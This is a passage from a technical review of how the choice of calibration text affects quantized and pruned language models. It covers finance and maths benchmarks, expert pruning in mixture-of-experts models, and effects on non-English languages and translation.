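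GPTQ did badly on this model in maths too, scoring 35.85% where AWQ scored 47.34%. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a broad comparison of compression methods, also quantized Qwen2.5-7B to four bits and found no such gap. Both methods scored 86.58% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on the harder MATH-500 GPTQ scored 72.6% and AWQ 72.2%. The gap therefore seems more likely to come from a problem with one particular GPTQ set-up, or with the scoring of its answers, than from a general rule that 16 passages beat 128.

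### Damage and recovery

Ye and colleagues argue that the benefit of a better calibration sample depends on how much compression has damaged a skill, not on how specialised the skill is. They tested this in finance, which includes both easy labelling tasks and calculations over company reports.

The researchers compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways: plain rounding, GPTQ and AWQ at four bits, SmoothQuant at eight bits, SparseGPT with half the weights removed, and Wanda with four of every eight adjacent weights removed. They calibrated each method except plain rounding on WikiText, on C4 and on FinMix, a collection of 2,042 short examples that they built from the training portions of their ten test benchmarks. Each sample had about 260,000 tokens. They gave each task an equal share of FinMix's tokens and removed any example that also appeared in a test set.

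In six of the ten tasks, the model had to assign a label, such as a central bank's policy stance. In the other four, it had to answer questions, most of which required numbers from a report or table. All the methods harmed question answering more. Wanda, calibrated on WikiText, cut the average score on these four tasks from 62.7% to 21.9%. On FinQA, which requires combining several figures from a financial report, it cut accuracy from 43.9% to 6.7%.

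Ye and colleagues define damage as the original model's score minus the score after calibration on WikiText, and recovery as the points gained by using FinMix instead. For the question-answering tasks, the averages were as follows, with damage before the slash and recovery after it:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.7 / 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.1 |
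| AWQ, 4-bit | 1.7 / −1.0 | 1.6 / −0.9 | 0.8 / −0.3 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 5.5 / 3.0 | 2.3 / 0.7 | 1.9 / 1.0 |
| SparseGPT, pruned | 18.3 / 8.6 | 21.5 / 13.3 | 5.3 / 2.2 |
| Wanda, pruned | 40.8 / 8.1 | 22.0 / 5.6 | 11.4 / 2.3 |

Replacing WikiText with C4 produced both small gains and small losses, so changing the text was not enough by itself to improve results consistently. When the researchers repeated the pruning of Llama-3.1-8B with three different draws of WikiText, FinMix did better in all 36 comparisons, so its advantage did not come from one weak WikiText sample.

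Damage and recovery had a rank correlation of 0.74 over 90 observations, which covered the two eight-billion-weight models, five methods and nine tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean that damage and recovery ranked every case in the same order. The analysis excludes the tenth task, predicting share prices from tweets, because every model was close to guessing. On Llama-3.1-8B, each extra point of damage went with about 0.38 extra points of recovery. All the results for the other two models fell inside the range predicted from this relationship.

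The correlation is partly built into the definitions, because both quantities subtract the same WikiText score. For example, if the original model scores 60 and the compressed one would normally score 58 with either text, an unlucky WikiText sample might give 55 instead. The damage would then be 5 (60 minus 55) and the recovery 3 (58 minus 55), even though the choice of text makes no real difference. Errors of that size can't explain the large gains after pruning, but they could account for much of any relationship among the quantized models, where damage is often below two points. The correlation of 0.74 also reflects the fact that pruning does much more damage than quantization.

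Damage alone doesn't determine recovery either. On Qwen3-8B, SparseGPT and Wanda lowered question-answering scores by almost the same number of points, but FinMix restored more than twice as many points with SparseGPT as with Wanda. One likely reason is that SparseGPT, unlike Wanda, also adjusts the remaining weights to fit the sample. Wanda also had fewer options for which weights to remove, because it had to remove exactly four from each group of eight.

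It is less clear what FinMix restores. On two of the calculation tasks, it corrected 53% of the errors compression had introduced but only 16% of those the original model also made. Ye and colleagues read this as evidence that the text recovers lost ability instead of teaching new skills. That is plausible, but questions the original model gets right tend to be easier, so almost any change to a damaged model would fix a larger share of them. The same percentages for C4 would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

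Some of the recovery may have little to do with finance. In the worst configuration, the pruned model ran to the 2,048-token limit on about 45% of questions, usually because it repeated itself or drifted off topic, while the original models did so on fewer than 4%. FinMix cut these failures by more than half where they were most common. But FinMix changed both the subject and the format of the calibration text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the financial content or the short, task-like examples caused the improvement.

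The 70-billion-weight model lost less to pruning and so had less to recover. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more spare weights, but they tested only one model of that size and didn't examine the cause. A high starting score doesn't ensure a small loss, since Qwen3-8B began at 74.7% in question answering, close to the larger model's 77.3%, and lost far more.

They conclude from these results that developers should measure the damage from compression before changing the calibration text. A developer should first compress the model with general text, then compare it with the original on examples of the intended work, testing each kind of task separately. If little has been lost, changing the calibration text isn't worth the effort. If pruning has caused a large loss, the developer should recalibrate on examples in the format of the task, and prune less or switch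 methods if that isn't enough. Each new model should be checked separately. The rule is sensible for finance but untested elsewhere, and the gains that support it are close to a best case, since few developers will have calibration examples drawn from the same benchmarks as their tests.

### Whether quantized models are sensitive

Von Rad and colleagues found a similar benefit for pruned models outside finance. They calibrated SparseGPT on equal numbers of training problems from GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B then scored 55.0% on GSM8K, compared with 36.9% when calibrated on C4 and 76.8% before pruning. Some of this gain may come from calibrating and testing on the same kind of problem, but the model's score also rose from 48.3% to 56.9% on MMLU, a broad exam not included in the calibration data. The pruned Qwen2.5-7B improved from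 43.2% to 59.0% on MATH-500 but fell from 75.4% to 71.1% on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a short passage.

The same text did not reliably improve reasoning in models quantized with AWQ, and it sharply lowered some other scores. Qwen2.5-7B's HellaSwag score fell from 79.55% to 54.57% (54.67% in the paper's detailed table). Its ARC-Challenge score fell from 54.35% to 42.49%, even though ARC-Challenge supplied a third of the calibration examples. LLaMA-3.1-8B lost 6.6 points on HellaSwag. Von Rad and colleagues conclude that quantization is "significantly less sensitive" to calibration data than pruning. That fits their reasoning scores, but the 25-point fall on HellaSwag is larger than any change the new text caused in their pruned models.

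HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so chance in the choice of questions can't explain the fall. But maths text does not seem to have this effect on AWQ in general. When He and colleagues calibrated AWQ on MathQA, the same Qwen model's average score on seven commonsense tests, including HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, fell by only one point. Falls as large as von Rad's on those two tests alone would have lowered the average by about five points. The difference could come from the particular examples or the software, and von Rad and colleagues don't report repeated runs that would help explain it.

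Much of the apparent disagreement about quantization arises because research groups compared different kinds of text. Williams and Aletras compared broad English corpora and found differences of a fraction of a point. He and colleagues got much the same result with such corpora. Under AWQ, LLaMA3-8B's maths score was 36.46% with WikiText, 37.19% with C4 and 37.36% with SlimPajama. They found large effects when they switched to text on a single subject. Using GPTQ, Chimoto and colleagues found that a change of language can also matter at four bits.

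Two studies disagree about whether calibrating on specialised text helps. With AWQ at four bits, He and colleagues gained 5.4 points in maths on LLaMA3-8B by using MathQA, while Ye and colleagues lost a point in financial question answering on Llama-3.1-8B by using FinMix. FinMix came from the same benchmarks as the tests, which should have favoured a gain, but its tokens were spread over ten tasks, which may have weakened its effect on any one of them. The finance results deserve more weight because the quantized models mostly score at or slightly below the originals, as expected, and every model answered the same questions from the same prompts without random sampling.

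The kind of test also affects the answer. A multiple-choice score usually depends on which of a few given answers the model ranks as most probable, so a small error matters only if it changes the ranking. A written calculation can run to hundreds of tokens, and one wrong digit can make the result wrong. In the finance study, GPTQ lowered scores by 0.7 points on the labelling tasks and 5.5 on question answering. Studies that rely on multiple-choice tests will therefore tend to understate how sensitive quantization is in practice.

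Bit width probably matters too, but none of these four studies of calibration text quantized models below four bits. At eight bits, SmoothQuant lowered scores by less than a point on average, leaving almost nothing to recover. At three bits, Lin and colleagues had earlier found that a mismatched sample clearly worsened GPTQ's perplexity. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which step-by-step reasoning and instruction following largely survived at four bits but deteriorated sharply at two. If their rule holds at two bits, the choice of text should matter much more for two-bit models than for the four-bit models researchers usually test.

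The HellaSwag result is another reason to measure how much compression has damaged an ordinary four-bit model before changing the calibration text. If the damage is small, a narrow sample can help only a little, and it may make the model lose skills that the developer isn't testing.

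## Which experts are kept when a mixture-of-experts model is pruned?

Pruning a mixture-of-experts model usually means deleting whole experts, and the ones kept are mostly those that respond most strongly to the calibration text. In some tests, pruned models calibrated on ordinary web text scored almost as well as the original on multiple-choice questions but solved no coding problems. Other studies found that the choice of text made little difference, but they used a model with fewer experts, trained the model again after pruning, or ran no coding tests.

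### Why deleting an expert is a coarse cut

In an ordinary (dense) model, every token passes through all the weights of a layer. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many sub-networks, called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and runs eight of them per token. It needs little compute because only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights are active for each token, but all 30 billion must be held in memory. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, takes up about 750 gigabytes even at eight bits per weight.

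Deleting experts saves memory, but it is much coarser than deleting single weights. One expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B holds about 4.7 million weights, and one in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b holds about 25 million. An expert's weights are all kept or all deleted, so if the expert scores badly overall, its useful weights are deleted with the rest.

When a token would have gone to a deleted expert, the router picks the next-best one that remains. The deleted expert's output is replaced by one the layer wouldn't normally have used for that token. *REAP THE EXPERTS* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) identifies this substitution as the main source of error. For tokens that wouldn't have used the deleted expert, the layer computes exactly what it did before, so a deletion that is harmless for one kind of text can badly damage the model's performance on another.

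### Two selection rules

One rule is to keep the experts that best reproduce the layer's original output on the calibration text, similar to minimizing the layer-wise error described earlier. *Not All Experts are Equal* (2024) applied this rule to Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer, by testing every possible set of experts to keep in a layer. Keeping six of eight experts means testing only 28 sets, but keeping 24 of 32 means testing about 10.5 million, and keeping 64 of 128 means testing about 2 × 10³⁷, so models with more experts per layer need a shortcut.

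The other rule scores each expert separately. Lasby and colleagues' version, REAP, uses

score of expert j = average of gⱼ(x) × ‖fⱼ(x)‖ over the tokens x that the router sends to expert j

where gⱼ(x) is the router's weight for the expert and ‖fⱼ(x)‖ is the size of the expert's output. REAP then deletes the lowest-scoring experts in each layer, usually 25% or 50% of them.

Suppose one expert receives 10,000 tokens of the sample, with a router weight of 0.1 and outputs of size 5. Another receives 50 tokens, with a weight of 0.4 and outputs of the same size. Their scores are 0.5 and 2, so REAP ranks the second higher, while a rule that counts tokens would rank the first higher. Lasby and colleagues chose an average to protect specialists that are rarely active but matter when they are.

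The protection covers only specialized experts that the sample activates. An expert that receives no calibration tokens scores zero and is pruned first, as Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) point out in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. If a few tokens from a web page reach a coding expert, its output on them may not be representative of its output on code.

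### Code or web text

Lasby and colleagues calibrated each method on C4 and on evol-codealpaca, a set of programming tasks with solutions. They tested three pruning rules and two methods that merge similar experts instead of deleting them. These are the scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B after a 25% reduction in experts, in per cent:

| Method | Coding, code text | Coding, C4 | Multiple choice, code text | Multiple choice, C4 |
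|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.8 | 55.8 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Pruning by token count | 55.3 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 70.9 |
| Pruning by total output size | 55.4 | 0.0 | 60.3 | 71.3 |
| REAP | 55.1 | 50.8 | 66.5 | 70.2 |
| M-SMoE (merging) | 53.7 | 0.0 | 55.8 | 70.8 |
| HC-SMoE (merging) | 50.5 | 52.9 | 67.4 | 64.1 |

With C4 as the calibration data, three of the five methods produced models that solved no coding problems, but those models stayed within 1.3 points of the original on multiple choice. A developer who ran only the multiple-choice tests would have chosen C4 for all three methods. REAP performed well at this pruning level, but after it removed half the experts, it scored 21.7% on coding when calibrated with C4 and 54.1% when calibrated with code.

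HC-SMoE is an exception. It did better at coding when calibrated on C4 than on code text. It runs every expert on every token of the sample, so it has data even on experts that web text rarely activates. That may explain why it didn't collapse with C4, but not why code text was worse.

*How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (2026) reports a similar collapse in OLMoE, a smaller model, when a quarter of its experts were removed using C4 as the calibration text. Under all seven scoring rules, the model's score on one set of coding problems fell from 34.1% to below 1%. The best multiple-choice average under any of the rules was 59.4%, down from 65.3% before pruning.

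It is less clear that the subject of the text is what matters. Benazir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, used REAP to remove 30% of the experts from Qwen3.6-35B and changed only the calibration text. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the model scored 28.1% when calibrated on C4, 66.5% on code and 72.0% on maths. C4 gave the best result on GSM8K's maths problems. The advantage of code and maths text on HumanEval may come partly from format, because both sets consist of tasks with worked answers, while C4 consists of web pages.

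Lasby and colleagues also tried a general mix of code, maths and creative writing, with three times as many samples in total. Specialised text still gave higher scores on the matching tasks, but switching to the mix lowered REAP's scores less than those of the other methods. The mix contained the same three subjects as the tests, so the experiment doesn't show how pruning affects performance on a subject the mix leaves out.

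Adding material that the calibration set lacks can improve the pruned model considerably. *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text, after half its experts were removed. The default calibration set was mostly conversations about natural images. A more varied set raised the score on questions about charts by 13.9 points and the score on another test by 4.1 points, and barely changed the scores on two others.

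### How stable the choice is within a subject

Very little text is enough to find the experts for one subject. In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) ranked the 256 experts in each layer of DeepSeek-R1 by the total router weight each received and kept the top 128. With five coding examples, they found over 90% of the experts they would have picked from a larger sample, and with 25 examples they found 99%. Selections based on samples from four sets of competition maths problems shared more than 84% of their top 128 experts, whereas two random selections would share half.

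The top 16 experts for each subject (maths, science and coding) barely overlapped. Dong and colleagues then deleted the experts that were in the top 128 for one subject but not for the other two. Deleting the maths experts cut the score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, by 9.8 points, while science fell by 1.7 and coding rose by 2.0. Deleting the science experts cut the science score by 11.8 points and the coding score by only 2.3.

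The pruning method EASY-EP multiplies router weight by output size, as REAP does, but adds up the results instead of averaging them. It also gives more weight to the tokens that the experts change most. With 25 examples per subject, it removed half the experts and kept the average score at 66.6%, compared with 67.2% for the full model. But each pruned model was good mainly at the subject it was calibrated on. The one calibrated on coding scored 38.0% on AIME 2024, down from 77.1%, and the one calibrated on maths scored 3.5% on operating-system tasks, down from 40.5%.

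The best calibration data combined problems with DeepSeek-R1's own answers, and the pruned model scored 79.2% on AIME 2024. Ordinary pretraining text about maths gave only 29.3%, so matching the subject wasn't enough either. General web text from Common Crawl gave zero on both AIME 2024 and coding, and 28.9% on four-option science questions, where guessing would give 25%.

Dong and colleagues also built one model for all the subjects by averaging each expert's scores across subjects. This model averaged 61.5%, over 90% of the original model's average, but its finance score fell from 82.1% to 58.0%.

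### English text and other languages

Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported more reassuring results in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*. They pruned gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer, using the reconstruction rule with a shortcut search. The model did best with about three-quarters of its experts and roughly matched the original with half. Adding calibration text beyond a small sample did not consistently help, which fits Dong and colleagues' results.

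English C4 also worked well for all seven languages tested (English, Arabic, German, French, Japanese, Russian and Chinese) as long as pruning was moderate. When few experts remained, performance fell faster with English C4 than with exam questions in each language, but this comparison changed the type of text as well as the language.

The tests covered maths problems and multiple-choice exams but not coding or long-form writing, and the language comparison used only multiple choice. Salim and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model on a limited set of reasoning and knowledge benchmarks.

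Salim and colleagues compared calibration subjects on only two tests. Calibrating on maths gave 40.8% on MathQA and 58.5% on MMLU, while calibrating on C4 gave 38.9% and 61.7%. Oddly, both pruned models beat the original, which scored 36.5% and 56.3%. The prompt format may be responsible. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the unpruned gpt-oss-20b scores 49% on MMLU with plain prompts but 72% in its chat format. If Salim and colleagues also used plain prompts, their baseline understates what the original model can do, and gaps of two or three points between the pruned models mean little.

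Rasymas and Kvedaras found a much larger language effect. They used REAP to prune four models with 64 to 256 experts per layer. Removing a quarter of the experts using English calibration data lowered reading comprehension scores by a median of 1.7 points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. In the worst case, Qwen3-30B-A3B still scored 93.3% in English, but its Lithuanian score dropped from 89.9% to 22.3%, no better than guessing. Calibrating on Lithuanian prevented most of the loss without significantly harming English comprehension.

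Yet English and Lithuanian calibration kept 90–94% of the same experts. Even two samples of similar text can differ by about that much. *RAZOR* (2026) reports 89.5% agreement between REAP's choices on separate samples when the samples were small and half the experts were removed. Rasymas and Kvedaras used about two million tokens per sample, so chance should have affected their results less. They point to the last layers, where eight experts received 55–72% of the selections for Lithuanian text, compared with 19–39% for English. Pruning with English calibration removed some of those eight. The share of experts in common is therefore a poor guide to the damage, because it counts every expert equally.

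### What could reconcile the results

Kim and colleagues found the opposite combination, a large change in the chosen experts and a small change in scores. They kept eight of the 128 experts in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, joined them into a dense model, and trained it on 0.3 billion tokens to imitate the original (distillation). Replacing WikiText with text from another domain changed 22–30% of the selected experts, or about two in eight. When they repeated the training with experts chosen on maths and then on a mix of benchmark questions, average accuracy was 44.4% and 45.0% respectively, compared with 43.4% for WikiText. They cite these differences of 1.0 and 1.6 points as evidence of robustness. They didn't repeat the training for code, which had changed the selection most.

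The later training probably accounts for much of this. Before that training, none of the 350 versions had a perplexity below 2,000, so they could barely predict text. The versions that were trained further all learned from the same teacher and the same web text, which would tend to even out differences in their starting points. The result is weak evidence about models deployed straight after pruning, as in the other studies.

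The number and size of the experts may explain part of Salim and colleagues' result. Lasby and colleagues found that C4 calibration hurt models with many small experts more. When REAP removed a quarter of the experts, switching the calibration data from code to C4 lowered Mixtral's coding score from 26.3% to 23.0%, but lowered the score of ERNIE-4.5-21B, which has 64 experts per layer, from 51.2% to 13.3%. A large expert presumably handles many kinds of text, so almost any sample will activate it. Kim and colleagues likewise found that the gap between the best and worst selection rules was 7.1 points with 128 experts but 1.6 points in gpt-oss-20b, which has 32. The number of experts can't be the whole explanation, though, because REAP lost only about four points on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has twice as many experts as ERNIE.

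The share of experts removed matters in nearly every study. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the gap between code and C4 calibration under REAP grew from 4 points with 25% of experts removed to 32 points with 50% removed. Random variation between calibration samples is far smaller. In *GEAR²* (2026), three calibration batches gave REAP average scores within 0.3 points of each other at 25% and within 1.1 points at 50%. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026), a study of multilingual commercial tasks, recommends removing at most 25% of experts for products that generate text. At 50%, REAP lost 25 points on writing email templates.

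The type of test could matter just as much. Lasby and colleagues found that a pruned model's multiple-choice average can stay almost intact while its coding ability disappears, and Salim and colleagues ran no coding test that could have revealed such a loss. But the Lithuanian collapse appeared on a multiple-choice test, so such tests can detect some failures. Running a coding benchmark on gpt-oss-20b after C4 calibration would help separate the explanations. If the model could still code, the size of its experts would be the more likely reason for Salim and colleagues' result; otherwise, it would be their choice of tests.

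## Does calibrating on English harm other languages?

Compression calibrated on English often makes a model worse at predicting text in other languages. In one study, the result was worse than plain rounding, which uses no calibration text. The effect on tasks such as exam questions is smaller and much less consistent. The harm is mostly milder when a method prunes or rounds single weights than when it deletes whole experts, which caused the Lithuanian collapse described in the last section. For these single-weight methods, researchers disagree about whether the language of the calibration text matters at all.

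The layer-wise error gives a reason to expect some harm. In the two-weight example, calibrating on English text made the unit lose the weight it needed for Swahili. But languages share much of a model, so English text also protects the parts that English shares with other languages. Only experiments can show how far that protection extends.

### Pruning

*Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*, by Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024), was the first systematic study of how the calibration language affects pruning. They pruned models from Meta's Llama-3 family and Cohere's multilingual Aya-23 family, using calibration text in seven languages and in bilingual and multilingual mixes.

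Matching the calibration language to the test language clearly helped the models predict text. After SparseGPT pruned Llama-3 8B, the model's perplexity on Arabic was 17.2 with Arabic calibration and 34.4 with English. But on tasks, matching the language gave the best score in only 26 of 50 comparisons.

Kurz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing language-specific features, which make the model's text fluent and coherent, from features shared across languages, which support understanding and reasoning. Calibrating on Arabic mainly protects the Arabic-specific features, which improves perplexity, but it may do little for the shared ones. They later retitled the paper to stress the limits of language-targeted pruning.

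The explanation is plausible, since most tokens in ordinary text are word endings, function words and other things that a model can predict without much knowledge. But it doesn't fit the Lithuanian result, where calibrating on Lithuanian preserved reading comprehension. Perhaps fluency was the limiting factor there, since a model that can no longer process Lithuanian sentences can't answer questions about them, even if its general reasoning is intact.

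Wibowo et al. (2025) found a similarly loose link between the language of the text and how much it helped when they removed whole layers from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They retrained the pruned models on text in a single language, which goes well beyond calibration. Retraining helped with every language they tried, and even Swahili improved the models by about 5%. The best choice was Japanese for Qwen and Indonesian for Llama, although neither language dominates the models' training data.

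### Perplexity after four-bit quantization

Chimoto and colleagues compared eight calibration samples for GPTQ and AWQ. Five were in a single language each. These were an English sample and its machine translations into French, Swahili, Chinese and isiXhosa, which kept the content the same. The other three were mixes from the multilingual version of C4. One was an unbalanced random draw, one took equal shares from the ten test languages, and one drew on all 112 languages in the corpus. Each sample held about a million tokens for GPTQ and about a quarter of a million for AWQ.

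These are some of the perplexities of Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia articles:

| Test language | Original model | Plain rounding | GPTQ, English | GPTQ, test language | GPTQ, ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.33 | 8.33 | 8.30 | 8.30 | 8.18 |
| French | 5.70 | 6.32 | 6.69 | 6.41 | 6.19 |
| Chinese | 9.53 | 11.09 | 12.24 | 11.23 | 10.79 |
| Swahili | 6.51 | 7.84 | 8.73 | 9.63 | 7.22 |
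| isiXhosa | 69.30 | 84.21 | 89.28 | 79.85 | 77.44 |
| Sesotho | 17.58 | 23.27 | 28.45 | Not tested | 20.69 |
| Hausa | 11.01 | 15.67 | 19.00 | Not tested | 14.30 |

GPTQ did worse than plain rounding in all nine other languages when calibrated on English, but better in all ten languages when calibrated on the ten-language mix. This is the most direct evidence that calibrating on English can harm other languages rather than just fail to help them.

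The mix also beat the matching language in all five cases where both were available. Chimoto and colleagues write that individual languages gain most from matching, but on this model that holds for AWQ and not for GPTQ. The mix's advantage may come partly from its native text, since the non-English single-language samples were translations. Chimoto and colleagues did repeat the experiment with native web pages and Wikipedia articles, and they report that diverse samples still beat English ones.

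The ten-language mix produced the 3.52-point average drop in perplexity mentioned earlier. Perplexities aren't directly comparable across languages, because tokenizers split some languages into more and smaller pieces than others, and the languages with the highest values dominate a plain average. IsiXhosa and Sesotho account for more than half of the drop. In relative terms, perplexity fell by about a quarter in Hausa and Sesotho, 13% in isiXhosa, 7% in French and 1% in English. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average drop was a little over one point.

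Language doesn't easily explain some of the other results. Calibrating on Swahili made Llama worse at Swahili but made Qwen better (a perplexity of 13.70, against 14.96 with English). When Chimoto and colleagues added computer code to the Swahili sample, Llama's Swahili perplexity fell from 9.63 to 7.45. Code alone gave an average perplexity of 19.26 across ten languages, better than any of the five single-language samples. But adding code to the ten-language mix raised its average from 18.10 to 20.18, while adding both code and maths lowered it to 17.91.

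Chance probably moves GPTQ's average on this model by a point or two, though there were no repeated runs to measure this. A gain of 3.52 points is therefore less impressive than it looks, but its direction is credible because all ten languages improved.

The calibration language hardly affected AWQ. Calibrating Llama on isiXhosa instead of English lowered perplexity from 66.5 to 64.3 in isiXhosa and by 3–4% in the related Bantu languages Zulu and Sesotho. BLOOMZ, an older model trained on 46 languages, changed even less. Its English perplexity stayed between 14.38 and 14.55 whatever the calibration sample, and calibrating on isiXhosa did not help it in isiXhosa.

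### Task scores after four-bit quantization

Chimoto and colleagues also gave the GPTQ versions of Llama three multilingual tests, and concluded that the gains in perplexity carry over to tasks. The scores only weakly support this. On Global MMLU, a translated exam, the model averaged 48.90% with English calibration and 50.45% with the 112-language mix, each with a standard error of about 1.07 points. If the two scores were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about three times in ten. All the versions answered the same questions, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than the standard errors suggest. But the 112-language mix was the best of seven alternatives to English, and the best of seven would usually beat English even if the choice of calibration language made no difference.

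The gaps on the other two tests were about as uncertain. On XNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, Swahili calibration scored highest at 46.19%, compared with 45.51% for English. On XStoryCloze, where the model picks the right ending for a story, the ten-language mix scored highest at 65.82%, compared with 64.97% for English.

The one large effect that stands out is a loss from Swahili calibration, which lowered the Global MMLU average to 44.30%, about three standard errors below the average with English calibration. More than half of the drop came from French, where the score fell from 57.5% to 44.0%. The Swahili score stayed at 37.75%.

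The detailed scores include eight cases in which the model was calibrated and tested in the same non-English language. Compared with English calibration, the score rose in two of them, stayed the same in one and fell in five. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, but Chinese calibration lowered the Chinese XNLI score from 39.2% to 35.3%, which is hard to attribute to chance alone. On tasks, the four-bit results therefore resemble Kurz and colleagues' results for pruning, in that matching the calibration language to the test language does not reliably raise the score.

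Chimoto and colleagues also correlated perplexity with accuracy on two tests in three languages, across the calibration settings. All six rank correlations were negative, as expected, ranging from −0.14 to −0.70. With only eight settings, none is significant at the usual 5% level.

### When other languages harm maths and code

Replacing English calibration text with another language can also lower a model's scores. A study by He and colleagues calibrated on parts of C4 in different languages and tested maths and programming. LLaMA3-8B, compressed to four bits with GPTQ, scored 31.22% in maths with English text and 16.72% with Japanese. Its code score was 34.83% with English and 13.25% with the worst of the other languages. Qwen2.5-7B was far less affected. With Chinese text, it lost about 4% of its code score, compared with 54% for LLaMA3-8B.

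They attribute the losses to the models' mostly English training data and to differences in which parts of the model each language activates. That could also explain why Qwen, from a Chinese company, did so much better in Chinese.

The losses in LLaMA3-8B are surprisingly large for four-bit rounding. They exceed any the same researchers found when they changed the subject of the calibration text, and the model's code score falls to less than a third of the 43.03% it had before compression. However, the two English baseline scores are identical to those He and colleagues report elsewhere for WikiText, so the comparison may have changed the corpus as well as the language.

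Chimoto and colleagues found that the closely related Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.5% on the English exam after GPTQ with Chinese text, slightly above the 64.0% it scored with English text. But multiple-choice exams tend to understate such damage, so both results could be right.

He and colleagues also found that calibrating in the matching language beat calibrating in English on a multilingual version of ARC, the school science test. This conflicts with the eight cases above, and neither set of results is strong enough to settle the question. Together, they give developers a reason to keep some English in the calibration sample when a model has to reason or write code, even if most of its users write in another language.

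### Importance matrices

Many people who run models on their own computers use llama.cpp, a free program that reads compressed models in a file format called GGUF. Iwan Kawrakow developed a widely used family of compression schemes for these files. The number in each scheme's name is the approximate number of bits per weight, so Q4_K_M uses a little over four bits and Q2_K uses between two and three.

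The software can round weights without any text, or it can use an importance matrix. To make one, a user runs a document through the original model while the software records the average squared activation of each input. These averages are the diagonal entries of C, divided by the number of tokens. The software then chooses the grid for each small block of weights so that errors on more active inputs count for more. Unlike GPTQ, this method doesn't use correlations between inputs, so the result should depend less on the choice of text.

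Volunteers supply much of the calibration text. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (Borgersen and Goodwin, 2025) describes the text used for one of the most prominent collections of GGUF files. Colin Kealty, who publishes on Hugging Face as Bartowski, compiled the text with help from two users known as Dampf and Kalomaze. It consists mainly of English snippets from a range of subjects. Kealty makes it public, which allowed Borgersen and Goodwin to test it.

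They had GPT-4o translate the document into Norwegian and Malayalam, a language of southern India, and removed the non-English passages from the original. A small part (0.63%), mostly riddles based on spelling and wordplay, could not be translated. They then made three importance matrices for Llama 3.3 70B and used each to compress the model to about four, three and two bits, which reduced it from 131 gigabytes to between 23 and 38. They tested every version on MixEval, a collection of questions from existing benchmarks, in English and in Norwegian translation.

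The language of the calibration text made no significant difference. Norwegian text didn't improve the Norwegian scores, and Malayalam text didn't lower the English or Norwegian scores. On the free-form English questions, the two-bit versions calibrated on Norwegian and Malayalam text did differ from the one calibrated on English, with p-values below 0.05, but neither difference was significant after correcting for the twelve comparisons.

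This is good evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a small one. Each multiple-choice score is based on 2,000 questions, so the tests would usually miss a difference of less than about two points. The conditions also favoured a null result, because the model was large and Norwegian is related to English and uses the same alphabet. Borgersen and Goodwin didn't test the models in Malayalam, where English calibration would have been more likely to do harm.

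*Bielik 7B v0.1* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2024) describes a 7-billion-weight model that Polish developers adapted from Mistral 7B. They compiled a calibration document in Polish and English, with the emphasis on Polish, and compared compressed files made with and without the resulting matrix. At eight bits the two were identical. At about four bits, the matrix lowered perplexity from 3.988 to 3.973, compared with 3.939 for the uncompressed model. At Q2_K, it lowered perplexity from 4.70 to 4.35. With the matrix, the Q2_K model also agreed with the original on the most likely next token 84.6% of the time, up from 81.1%.

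Ociepa and colleagues therefore show that an importance matrix is worth having, especially below four bits, but they never tried one made from English alone, so they don't show that Polish text was needed. A matrix made from Kealty's document would have been the obvious comparison. Their results are compatible with the Norwegian ones, since having a sample may matter a good deal even if its language matters little.

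### Less-resourced languages and written output

The Norwegian and Polish studies don't cover the case that should worry developers most, a model compressed to very few bits and used in a language with little training text and a different script. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) reports a few results for this case. It compared Bengali with English calibration text and scored French and Bengali translations with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality.

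| Model and format | French, English text | French, Bengali text | Bengali, English text | Bengali, Bengali text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, original | 77.7 | 77.7 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| First model, Q4_K_M | 77.2 | 77.3 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| First model, Q2_K | 73.8 | 73.5 | 44.9 | 48.0 |
| Second model, original | 81.7 | 81.7 | 72.4 | 72.4 |
| Second model, Q4_K_M | 81.6 | 81.6 | 63.9 | 65.8 |

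When compression lowered the Bengali translation score by half a point, the language of the calibration sample made no difference. When it lowered the score by 8.5 points, Bengali text recovered 1.9 of them, and when it lowered the score by 30.7, Bengali text recovered 3.1. Using Bengali text lowered the French score by at most 0.3 points. The pattern looks like the relationship between damage and recovery that Ye and colleagues found in finance, although three cases are very few. At two bits, Bengali text recovered only a tenth of the loss, so a developer who needs Bengali would do far better to use four bits.

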